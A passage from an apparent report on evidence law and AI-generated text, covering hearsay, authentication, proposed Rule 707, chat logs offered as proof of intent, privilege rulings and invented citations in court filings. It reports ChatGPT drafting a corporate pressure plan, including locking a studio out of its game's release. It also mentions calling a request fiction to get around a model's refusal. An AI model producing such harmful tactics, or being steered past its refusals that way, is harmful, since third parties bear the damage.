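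The rule is hardest to apply to the letter that nobody read. Adoption under paragraph (B) is doubtful, because the owner did not know what the letter contained and had not vouched for the model to the customer. The owner might also argue that the sentence was not a statement, because no person intended it as an assertion. That argument partly defeats itself, because the hearsay rule excludes only statements. The owner would then have to object on relevance, arguing that a sentence with no human source proves nothing about what the shop knew.

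That argument is good if the judge is sure the letter went out unread, but judges will seldom be sure. The chat log doesn't show whether anyone read it, and the main witness is the owner, who has a strong motive to deny reading it. So a court would probably admit the unread letter too, as the shop's own statement under paragraph (A), and let the owner explain it to the jury. If both sides agreed that nobody had read it, the better ruling would be to exclude it as proof of knowledge. The customer could still use it to show that the shop sent letters without checking them.

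### Who typed it, who read it and what came before

The customer also has to authenticate the evidence by showing that it is what the customer says it is. The standard is low, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. An email header or the owner's testimony would be enough to authenticate the letter. The shop cannot defeat authentication by proving that a model wrote the text, because the customer claims only that the shop sent it. The chat log is harder to authenticate, especially if the owner, the packer and a part-time bookkeeper share one account. Login records help, and so do details in a prompt that only one of them would have known.

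Someone could also easily forge a chat log with a chatbot. The committee's draft Rule 901(c) covers evidence, including text and video, that a party says was fabricated by generative AI. The party challenging the item would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding the draft back for now, partly because only fifteen judges said in a survey that they had dealt with deepfake issues.

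Once the customer has put the letter in evidence, the owner will want the jury to see the prompt. When one party introduces a statement, Rule 106 lets the opposing party require that the jury also see any other statement that in fairness belongs with it. A 2023 amendment lets the opposing party do so over a hearsay objection. The owner therefore has a good case for showing the one-line prompt beside the letter, even though the hearsay rule might have kept it out on its own. A defendant whose prompts look sinister could also use Rule 106 to show that the subject first came up in the model's output.

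Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. A first-person murder confession that a model wrote for a user's crime novel is an obvious candidate, because jurors may take it as the user's own confession. The rule can also limit the evidence presented by a party who blames the model. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), where a defendant wanted to demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message. The appeals court upheld the exclusion because he had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. Likewise, the shop should have to offer some evidence that a model drafted this letter before telling the jury that chatbots make things up.

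A party can avoid most of these disputes by using a text only for its effect on a reader. In the Western District of Wisconsin's *Beer, Larry et al v. The Travelers Home and Marine Insurance Company* (2020), homeowners accused their insurer of handling a hail claim in bad faith. The insurer had a hail report from an outside company, and the court held that the report could at least show the state of mind of the employee who had reviewed it. Chatbot output can be used the same way. If a chatbot had told the owner that this type of part often cracks in the cold, the customer could offer the answer to prove that the owner had received a warning, whether or not the warning was correct. But the customer would need evidence that the owner read the answer, because a log shows only that it was displayed.

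### Proposed Rule 707

None of these rules tests whether a model's answer is reliable. Rule 702 tests the reliability of expert testimony, including testimony from experts who use AI. Experts must base their opinions on sufficient facts and apply reliable methods to them. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) describes a lawsuit over an axe whose head had come off. After finishing his report, the plaintiff's expert asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head to its handle, and its answer agreed with his. The court allowed his testimony because he had formed his opinion before he asked, which was evidence that the opinion was his own.

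The gap concerns AI output that a party offers without an expert. In June 2025, the committee that oversees the rules process approved a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if a witness would have to be an expert to give the same evidence. It exempted simple scientific instruments. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated" covered technology that is not AI, and that the rule might encourage weak evidence. The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered the problem (Williams, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). Roth replied to the concern about encouraging weak evidence by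 writing that "the status quo already allows" AI evidence without an expert (letter quoted in Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

On May 7, 2026, the advisory committee settled on a new draft and then decided not to publish it. The draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines. It would require the party offering the output to show that the output will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and reflects reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to receive reasonable notice. Under the accompanying note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not proved it reliable.

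The committee wanted technologists and lawyers to examine the draft first, and it scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Officials have since been "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The rule is not in force, so courts are deciding these cases under older rules.

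Rule 707 would do little to help the shop in any case. The rule would apply if the customer asked a chatbot whether the part was defective and offered the answer as proof, because that is a question for an engineer. It would probably not apply to the apology, because the customer offers it as the shop's own account of what it knew, and giving that account takes no expertise.

### The English rules

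In England the customer would face no hearsay bar, because the Civil Evidence Act 1995 abolished it for civil cases and left judges to decide how much weight to give such evidence. The hearsay rule survives in criminal trials under the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 115, like Rule 801, limits statements to representations by a person. The rule applies when one of the person's purposes was to make someone believe the matter stated or to make a machine operate on the basis that it is true. A user who types facts into a chatbot so that it will draft from them fits the second purpose well. Separate rules on confessions generally let prosecutors use a defendant's own incriminating statements, which would include prompts.

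Section 129 deals with output more directly than any American rule. If a representation comes from something other than a person but depends for its accuracy on information that a person supplied, it is inadmissible as proof of the fact unless the party offering it proves that the information was accurate. Suppose the owner had given the model an inspection report to summarise. A prosecutor who wanted to use the summary would have to prove that the report was accurate. With the one-line prompt, nobody supplied any information about a defect, so a court might conclude that section 129 does not apply and treat the sentence as ordinary machine evidence. But the section also covers information supplied indirectly. The defence could answer that people supplied the training text and that no prosecutor could prove all of it accurate.

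In an article of December 2025, summarised in HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026), Shilun Zhou examines the 2003 Act with a view to reforming Chinese evidence law and reaches a stricter conclusion about chatbots. Zhou argues that courts should not accept their opinions directly as testimony. Most writers would exclude these opinions because nobody can cross-examine a chatbot. Zhou's reason is that a chatbot cannot have a moral motivation, so a judge is not justified in believing something merely because a chatbot said it. This is close to Sparrow and Flenady's point that a machine cannot vouch for anything. It is a good reason to reject a chatbot as a witness to what happened in the warehouse, but it has less force against the apology, because the customer is asking the court to rely on the shop that sent it.

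## Cases in which chat logs were used to prove intent

In several recent cases, the opposing side has used a person's private chat log as evidence of what that person wanted or planned. Users send little of this text to anyone but the chatbot, so often no recipient has relied on it and the user has signed nothing. The judge or jury has to decide whether a request, a complaint or a plan in the log reflects what the person really intended.

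### The Palisades fire trials

On January 1, 2025, a brush fire broke out on a hillside above Pacific Palisades, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Firefighters contained it, but it kept burning underground in roots and flared up on January 7 as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. Federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with arson.

At Rinderknecht's trial in June 2026, prosecutors argued that he had been lonely on New Year's Eve and angry at the rich, and used his ChatGPT history to show the anger. The lead investigator, Michael Montevidoni, testified that Rinderknecht had treated ChatGPT "like a diary" and asked it thousands of questions about his relationships, climate change and politics, according to MyNewsLA's *ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony* (2026). In July 2024, Rinderknecht asked for an image with Mother Nature on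 one side and corporations on the other. Another prompt, quoted in Bloomberg's *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect's vision of burning city* (2026), described burning trees and a fleeing crowd "screaming and suffering and drowning".

ChatGPT responded to these prompts with refusals and, eventually, images. Judge Anne Hwang let prosecutors show the jury the prompts but barred the images, after the defence lawyer, Steven Haney, argued that they would be "very, very prejudicial". Haney's argument was about prejudice, so the judge did not rule on whose images they were. Her decision did, however, leave the jury with the more informative half of the exchange, because the prompts show what Rinderknecht asked for. A finished picture also contains faces, colours and buildings that came from the software, and it could horrify a jury without telling them anything more about him.

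The wording of the prompts may not have been entirely his either. When ChatGPT did not comply, he swore at it and told it to "stick to what you said initially", then described a scene of environmental destruction on the left of the picture. This suggests that at least part of the layout came from an earlier output. In long sessions, users often repeat the model's phrases back to it, so an investigator has to check the earlier outputs before attributing a prompt to the user.

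ChatGPT told Rinderknecht that his request broke its content policy because it depicted widespread suffering. That policy concerns what images may contain, and a climate campaigner making a poster could have run into the same refusal, but a juror might take the refusal as an outside judgment that Rinderknecht was dangerous. His reply, "That's the reality", is better evidence of his views. One natural reading is that he thought the picture showed how the world already was, which is different from wanting to start a fire.

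Haney told jurors that his client had never asked for an image of a fire he had lit himself and had never expressed a wish to light one. He also asked Montevidoni whether he believed that Rinderknecht had wanted to burn down rich people's houses. Montevidoni replied that he could not speak to the defendant's intentions. The jury deadlocked, and *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty* (Ding and Weber, 2026) reports that the majority favored acquittal. One juror told CBS LA that the logs proved nothing and that she talked to the chatbot all the time, according to TechSpot (2026). She was angry that prosecutors had presented Rinderknecht's use of ChatGPT as a character flaw. She spoke only for herself, but many jurors will now have confided in a chatbot and know how they would look if someone read their conversations aloud.

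Prosecutors tried the defendant again in the autumn with a more focused case. *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (Ding, 2026) reports that they said less about his resentment of the rich and more about where he had been. They had photographs of his car at the base of the trail, phone data that tracked him up the hill, and camera images that showed when the fire started. To show his state of mind, they relied on Uber passengers he had driven that night and on texts to his girlfriend.

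Prosecutors also used a question he had asked ChatGPT while he was calling 911: "Are you at fault if a fire is lit because of your cigarettes?" They said this was part of an alibi he was building. A smoker who feared that his dropped cigarette had started the fire might ask this, but so might an arsonist who wanted an innocent explanation on record. The timing ties the question closely to this fire but doesn't show whether the fire was an accident or was staged to look like one. To distinguish the two, prosecutors needed their evidence that he was alone on the hill and their experts' opinion that nothing else had ignited the fire. Their argument didn't depend on ChatGPT's answer.

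The alibi theory also reverses the diary theory's assumption that the writer expects nobody else to read the words and so has little reason to pretend. If Rinderknecht typed the cigarette question for investigators to find, the question is evidence because it was insincere. Both theories can apply to the same log, since someone may confide in a chatbot for months and then stage one question. But a party that relies on both has to explain why a particular message is sincere or staged.

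The second jury convicted Rinderknecht on November 20, 2026. When deliberations began, ten jurors favoured conviction and only one voted not guilty. That juror said the strongest evidence was Rinderknecht's own testimony that he was on the hill and had neither smelled a fire nor seen fireworks. The two trials had different jurors and differently organised evidence, so we can't infer from the change in outcome how much the chat logs helped or hurt in either trial. Sentencing is set for March 2027.

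### A takeover plan in Delaware

The chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean games company, asked ChatGPT for help, and the company then did much of what it suggested. Krafton had bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and agreed to pay up to $250 million more, called an earnout, if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause. By spring 2025, the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, looked likely to trigger the earnout. Krafton removed all three in July, and the sellers' representative sued. The judge ruled against Krafton on March 16, 2026 (Will, 2026, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*).

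Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, was unhappy about the earnout before he asked ChatGPT about it. According to notes of a meeting on May 21, he asked whether there was any need to rush the game's release. On June 1, he complained to a colleague, Park, that the contract was a bad deal. He turned to ChatGPT after Park warned him the next day over Slack, a workplace messaging service, that the company would probably still owe the money if it dismissed the studio's leaders for cause, and that it would risk a lawsuit.

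ChatGPT answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". Kim admitted at trial that he later deleted this chat, but he had already described the answer to Park on Slack and complained that under this contract "we can only be dragged around". The court therefore had only Kim's paraphrase of the answer. The Slack message is arguably better evidence of his state of mind than the original chat would have been, because it shows that he read the answer, understood it and was annoyed by it, not just that it appeared on his screen.

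At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over". He also asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed. It produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which he shared with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month.

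| What ChatGPT proposed | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Keep repeating that quality and fans' trust come first, so that the dispute does not look like a big company against a small studio | Posted a message to fans on the studio's own websites, without the studio's involvement |
| Lock down publishing rights on Steam (an online games shop) and consoles, and access to the code | Took control of Steam publishing, so the studio could not release the game |
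| Prepare legal memorandums and log all communications | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected material on one founder's film work |
| Offer key staff packages to stay, and line up replacements | No matching step in Will's account |
| Combine legal and financial pressure with incentives, so that moderates at the studio push for compromise | Negotiated with Gill over a buyout, though Will does not trace these talks to the plan |
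| Nothing about dismissals in the summary that Will quotes | Dismissed both founders and Gill on July 1 |

The last row matters because the dismissals were the central breach of contract. Kim was considering them before he consulted ChatGPT, and Park had already advised him about them. People at Krafton made that decision in their own words. When talks stalled in late June, Yoon wrote that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." The lockout from Steam is much closer to ChatGPT's plan, and was part of the seizure of control that the court also found wrongful.

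Will's account describes what Kim asked for but quotes only the output, so a reader cannot tell whose idea the lockout was. Kim may have typed that he wanted to block the release and got his own idea back, or he may have asked an open question and got the lockout as a suggestion. In the first case, the plan would be direct evidence of a scheme he already had. In the second, one would need other evidence that he adopted the suggestion. Krafton's conduct supplied that evidence, because a company that locks a studio out of Steam has adopted the idea, wherever it came from. If Krafton had not acted on the plan, the missing prompts would have been the most important evidence.

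The model's words could also matter when nobody acted on them. Nobody could act on the answer that the earnout was difficult to cancel, but it helped show what Kim wanted to do and that he had learned of an obstacle. Like the insurer's hail report, the answer could be useful as evidence even if it was wrong. The request for a strategy is also evidence by itself, because someone who asks how to respond if talks fail is at least thinking about what to do then.

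The chats played a limited part in the judgment. To justify the dismissals, Krafton had to prove an intentional act of dishonesty, and it failed mainly because it had long known that the founders had stepped back from making games. It also argued that the three had downloaded company data in bulk. Will thought the downloads were wrong but protective and not intended to deceive. She added that even if they had counted as cause, an employer relying on misconduct it discovers after a dismissal must show that it would have dismissed the person for it. Will did not believe Krafton's witnesses on this point, because the company's true concern in June 2025 had been the payout. As evidence, she quoted Park's warning and Kim's complaint, described Project X, and cited the ChatGPT strategy in a footnote. The Slack messages would probably have been enough to support her finding without the ChatGPT strategy.

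The order of the chats also helps show whether the model gave Kim the idea. A defendant could argue that a chatbot led them into a plan they would never have formed on their own, and experiments discussed later in this report test whether a model's suggestions change people's opinions. Kim's messages from before June 2 make it hard to argue that the model supplied the motive, but the defense could still argue that it suggested particular tactics.

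The message to fans resembles the shop's apology letter. Kim had suggested having ChatGPT draft the message, which falsely stated that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game. Will did not establish whether ChatGPT wrote the false statement. She did not need to, because Krafton had posted the message and she therefore treated the statement as Krafton's.

The court restored Gill as chief executive and extended the earnout period to make up for his absence. On July 1, 2026, Krafton disclosed that the parties had settled and that the sellers' side had withdrawn the suit, according to *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* ("Krafton settles with former Unknown Worlds executives") (문, 2026). *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* (Wilson) adds that Gill stepped down again and that the game's developers will get larger bonuses. Because the suit was withdrawn, no appeals court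 will review Will's use of the chats.

### When the other side may read the chats

A chat log can prove intent only if the other side gets to see it. Two protections in American law might prevent that. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit, and its main purpose is to keep one side from reading the other's thinking. In February 2026, two federal courts considered whether chats with an AI are protected and reached different conclusions.

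Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors in the company GWG Holdings, learned in 2025 that he was the target of an investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on what he might argue about the facts and the law. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home. Judge Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that the government could read them.

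Judge Rakoff rejected the privilege claim because Claude is not a lawyer, which he considered reason enough. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because under Anthropic's privacy policy the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner's lawyers said that he had used Claude in order to talk to them, which Rakoff thought raised a closer question. But they had not told him to use it, so the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. If the lawyers had directed the work, Claude might have been like an accountant or other expert whom a lawyer brings in. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

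Work-product protection also failed, because Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' mental processes, and Heppner had worked alone. His lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but had not reflected it when he made them. Rakoff declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier decision from the same district that had protected material a client prepared without a lawyer's direction.

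A week earlier in Michigan, Sohyon Warner had been representing herself in a civil suit against Gilbarco, which demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, denied the demand. The civil rule protects documents prepared for trial "by another party or its representative", and Warner was acting as both. Gilbarco argued that she had given up the protection by typing her material into ChatGPT. Patti answered that a person loses work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons". He quoted with approval Warner's description of the request as an attempt to obtain "her thought process". He also denied the demand because it was late and the material was not relevant, or at best marginally so.

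Commentators disagree about how deeply the rulings conflict. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* treats them as the same principles applied to different facts, while McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Rakoff's refusal of work-product protection surprising. The facts explain much of the difference, because Warner had no lawyer and her own thinking was the only legal thinking on her side to protect. But Rakoff's reasoning would also appear to deny protection to a civil litigant who has a lawyer but uses a chatbot on their own initiative, even though the civil rule names parties as well as their representatives. *Shih* would protect that person, and Patti's reading of the rule probably would too.

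The judges also describe the chatbot differently. Rakoff compares Heppner's prompts to notes that he showed to a third party before showing them to his lawyer. Patti treats ChatGPT more like the word processor used to type the notes. Neither comparison establishes who composed the result. If Claude produced a defence that had not occurred to Heppner, the text is not simply a record of his thinking. The same is true of any argument that ChatGPT may have supplied to Warner. A court can still sensibly protect such an argument, because a litigant who keeps it in the file has considered it, so reading the file would reveal what they were considering.

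The next ruling, *Morgan v. V2X*, was decided in Colorado on March 30. A man suing his employer without a lawyer did not want to reveal which AI tool he used. According to the National Law Review, he argued that the answer would expose his strategy and leave him at a disadvantage against a company with its own AI systems. V2X wanted to keep its confidential documents out of platforms that store what users type. Mondaq's *AI on Trial*, which calls the law in this area unsettled, reports that the court agreed that work-product protection applies to a self-represented person's use of AI. But the court still made him disclose which tool he had used with confidential material, and it tightened the restrictions on putting such material into AI platforms. These are all trial-level rulings, and none of them binds a court in another district.

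Rakoff ruled only that the government could inspect the documents. He did not decide what they prove. A report on possible defences is poor evidence of what its author believed, because people test arguments they think are false or weak. A prompt in which Heppner told Claude what had happened at GWG would be much more useful to a prosecutor, unless the account was hypothetical. *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Heppner was awaiting sentencing.

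### Selection, venting and role-play

Prosecutors have an easier time when a prompt describes something the user has already done. After a night of vandalism in a Missouri university car park in 2025, police said they found a ChatGPT conversation on the phone of a student, Ryan Schaefer, about smashing cars and whether he would go to jail. Investigators can check that kind of prompt against the damage, but they can't do the same with a wish or a question about the future until somebody acts.

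In August 2026, The Washington Post counted at least 12 cases involving chat logs as evidence. That is a small and unusual sample. Rakoff cites an estimate that more than 800 million people use a single AI platform every week, and nobody hears about the ones who ask for pictures of burning cities and commit no crime. Prosecutors look through a person's chats after other evidence has pointed to that person, and they offer the passages that help their case. We therefore can't tell from the published cases how often an angry or alarming prompt comes before a crime.

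The size of the logs makes this worse. Suppose that one in every thousand prompts from an innocent person would look bad if a fire had just broken out nearby, and that prompts are independent of each other. The chance that a log of *n* prompts contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

With 3,000 prompts, that comes to about 95 percent. The figures are invented, but Rinderknecht had asked thousands of questions, so finding something about fire in his log is not surprising. The number of similar requests and their timing are more informative. He asked for burning forests many times, which is harder to explain by chance, though a preoccupation with climate change could also explain it. A jury needs to know how much more often people who commit the crime write such things than people who don't, and no one has measured that for chatbots.

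Models also make idle thoughts look organised. Someone who types that their business partner is cheating them and asks what they can do may receive options, a timetable and a list of pressure points, because models usually answer such requests that way. Kim's decision to share his "implementation roadmap by scenario" and Krafton's use of it are therefore strong evidence of his determination, while the roadmap's format alone is no evidence of it. If a user never mentioned such a plan again, its level of detail should count for almost nothing as evidence of intent.

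In role-play, the context for a prompt may be hundreds of messages away. A user may set up a story about an arsonist on Monday and type "I check the wind and light the brush" on Thursday, without repeating that it is a story. Read alone, Thursday's line looks like a plan or even a confession. But someone who is planning a fire could also call it fiction, perhaps to get around a refusal, so the label doesn't prove that it is. An investigator would want to check whether the character, place and weather come from the story or from the user's real life.

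## Cases about people who signed or swore to text a model drafted

People sign court papers, affidavits and police reports, but not private chat logs. A judge would first have to decide whether the shop adopted the apology letter as its own statement by sending it. A lawyer's signature on a brief leaves much less to decide, because court rules specify what the lawyer promises by signing.

### What the signature promises

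Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or the party personally if they have no lawyer, to sign every paper that goes to the judge in a US federal civil case. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as they know, the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel's *Letter of Amici Curiae in Support of Petition for Review* (2025) explains that section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure imposes a similar duty.

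Under these rules, who composed the paper does not matter. A partner who signs a junior colleague's draft makes the same promise as one who wrote every word, and the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the signer cannot delegate the duty. A lawyer who says "the model wrote it" explains how an error arose but does not show that anyone checked the paper. The shop's lawyer would be equally responsible for a false sentence in a brief they signed whether they had dictated it, edited around it, skimmed it or never read it.

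The lawyer's honesty matters mainly to the penalty. Courts ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so sincere belief in a non-existent case is no defence when looking it up takes a few minutes. A judge may impose only what is enough to deter a repetition, and a lawyer who lied usually needs more deterring than one who was careless. In some courts, intent also affects whether a judge can impose a sanction. When an opponent asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the filing. The lawyer gets no such chance if the judge raises the problem, so the federal appeals court in New York has required a finding of bad faith in those cases.

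### Invented cases in court papers

The New York requirement mattered in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that drew wide attention to invented citations. A passenger was suing an airline over an injury, and one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find precedents. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the decisions it cited. At least six of them did not exist. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also generated.

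Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, records that Castel found bad faith because of "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". This was largely about what the lawyers did after others had questioned the cases. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done early on.

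Later cases show the same division between the original error and the response to it. In California's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. He told the court that he had written the drafts himself and used ChatGPT to improve them, not knowing that it might invent things. His situation resembles the shop owner's, because the model added content during a task that did not seem to call for any. The appeals court still fined him $10,000. According to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (2025), it held that relying on non-existent authorities had breached his duties of candour and competence and made the appeal frivolous. Not knowing how models behave could not excuse him, because he had a duty to read the cases he cited, however he had found them.

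A lawyer who signs again after a warning is in a worse position. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, where opponents complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Too much trust in a model could explain the first brief, but by the second, the lawyers knew which passages were in doubt and chose to present the descriptions again. This is good evidence that they adopted the wording, though they may still have believed the descriptions without reading the cases.

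The English High Court distinguished carelessness from dishonesty in June 2025, when it decided *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* in a single judgment. In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute. She denied using generative AI. The court concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it, and that either would justify contempt proceedings. It chose not to start them, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had found them with AI, and his solicitor had relied on the client's research. The court thought this a lamentable failure but did not consider contempt, because the solicitor had not known that the cases were false. It also referred him to his regulator.

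People can also use a model's words without deciding to use a model. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, November 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Search engines now often place such answers above the ordinary results, so a lawyer who used one might honestly say that they never opened a chatbot. Legal research products can also hallucinate. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a study that tested leading AI tools for lawyers in 2024 and found that they hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of cases, though newer tools may do better.

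Courts often do not need to find out where an invented case came from. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on December 4, 2026, a defence lawyer admitted that two citations were fictitious and that she had not checked them well enough. She could not explain how they had got into the brief but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part. The court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide whether a model was involved, because lawyers must verify their authorities either way. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that a commercial tracker nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident. A count of how often models cause false citations should treat a case like this as uncertain, since people also misremember and miscopy references.

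### The Nevada County prosecutors

The source of errors in a prosecution filing is central to *Kjoller v. Superior Court* in California, because the defendant wants to know whether they were part of a wider practice. Kyle Kjoller was in custody on firearms charges in 2025 when his lawyers challenged his detention. The Nevada County District Attorney's response cited eight cases. According to Kjoller's petition, three did not exist and three others did not support the points the office cited them for. The petition also said that the response's table of authorities listed another fabricated case.

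The office first blamed "scrivener's errors", or slips in copying, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. By November 2025, it had admitted that AI caused errors in a different criminal case but still denied using generative AI for the filings in Kjoller's. In February 2026, it conceded that the citations bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, according to *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, a page by Civil Rights Corps, which represents Kjoller. AI is therefore the probable source, judging by how the citations look, but the concession doesn't establish who used which tool or whether the person behind the earlier denial knew it was false.

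No court has yet sanctioned the office in this case. The state appeals court at first refused to investigate, and Kjoller's prosecution ended in convictions on several felony firearms charges, as Government Technology reports. In January 2026, the California Supreme Court sent the matter back and told the appeals court to order the prosecutors to explain why it should not sanction them. Horvitz & Levy, a law firm that follows the court, calls this a "grant-and-transfer". Such an order requires the lower court to consider the question but does not decide it. In August 2026, the appeals court said it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence and make findings of fact.

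A referee can ask questions that can't be answered from the filings alone. If a prosecutor pasted in a model's answer without reading it, the remedy may be training and a rule about checking. But if supervisors knew about the problem and approved a misleading explanation, they were dishonest even though they never wrote or signed the brief. The scholars' 2025 letter adds that under California law a prosecutor can commit misconduct by misstating the law even without bad faith. The defendant's interest in a fair hearing is the same in both situations.

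### Counting the decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of these decisions. On October 10, 2026, it contained 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Most of the people involved had no lawyer. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, puts the number of cases involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

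The list had 569 cases on November 20, 2025, and 1,455 on May 17, 2026. Charlotin added about five a day between these dates, at a fairly steady rate.

Charlotin includes a decision if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Most entries concern fake citations, but some concern other invented content. He leaves out bare accusations, except for some unconfirmed cases that he judged belonged. He does not try to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court papers. The list omits errors that nobody noticed and errors that a judge noticed but ignored. It therefore shows that the problem is common and widespread, but gives no error rate, since nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and checked properly. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has similar limits, and reached 100 cases in October 2026 by counting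 suspected cases together with confirmed ones.

A party on the list may still have had a good case. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told the agency that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. Even when a model invents a precedent, a real one may support the same argument, and the judge can find it.

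### Sworn evidence

An affidavit (a written statement that someone swears is true) is valuable because it reports what one person remembers seeing, hearing or doing, which a court can't look up. If a model adds a plausible detail and the witness signs, the court no longer has the witness's own account, even if the detail happens to be correct.

Signing a sworn statement unread is also more serious than sending an unread letter. An English witness signs the words "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true". Someone who has not read the statement has no such belief about most of it. They may know that they are vouching for facts they have not checked, even if they don't know that a particular sentence is false. Perjury would still be hard to prove, because it generally requires a person to state something they know is false or do not believe.

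*Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case about a law against political deepfakes, clearly illustrates the difference between carelessness and lying. The state's expert was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. His sworn declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and had left the note "[cite]" where he meant to add a reference himself. The model apparently generated references in response to those notes. Hancock knew the field and stood by the substance of his opinions.

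In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the errors were unintentional but excluded Hancock's declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She wrote that the false citations had shattered his credibility with the court. The ruling was strict, since a corrected version might have contained good evidence, but judges rely on experts partly to check what they cannot check themselves, and Hancock had sworn to sources without checking them. Provinzino also suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they have used AI. The state still won at this stage of the case, because she had other reasons for refusing the plaintiffs' request to block the law.

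New South Wales has tried to prevent these problems with a ban. A practice note of its Supreme Court, which took effect in February 2025, prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references. The ban also covers using it to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. An affidavit must state that its maker did not use generative AI to produce its content. Experts need the court's permission to use it for their reports. Lawyers may use it for written arguments, but they must verify the citations and cannot rely only on another AI tool to do so.

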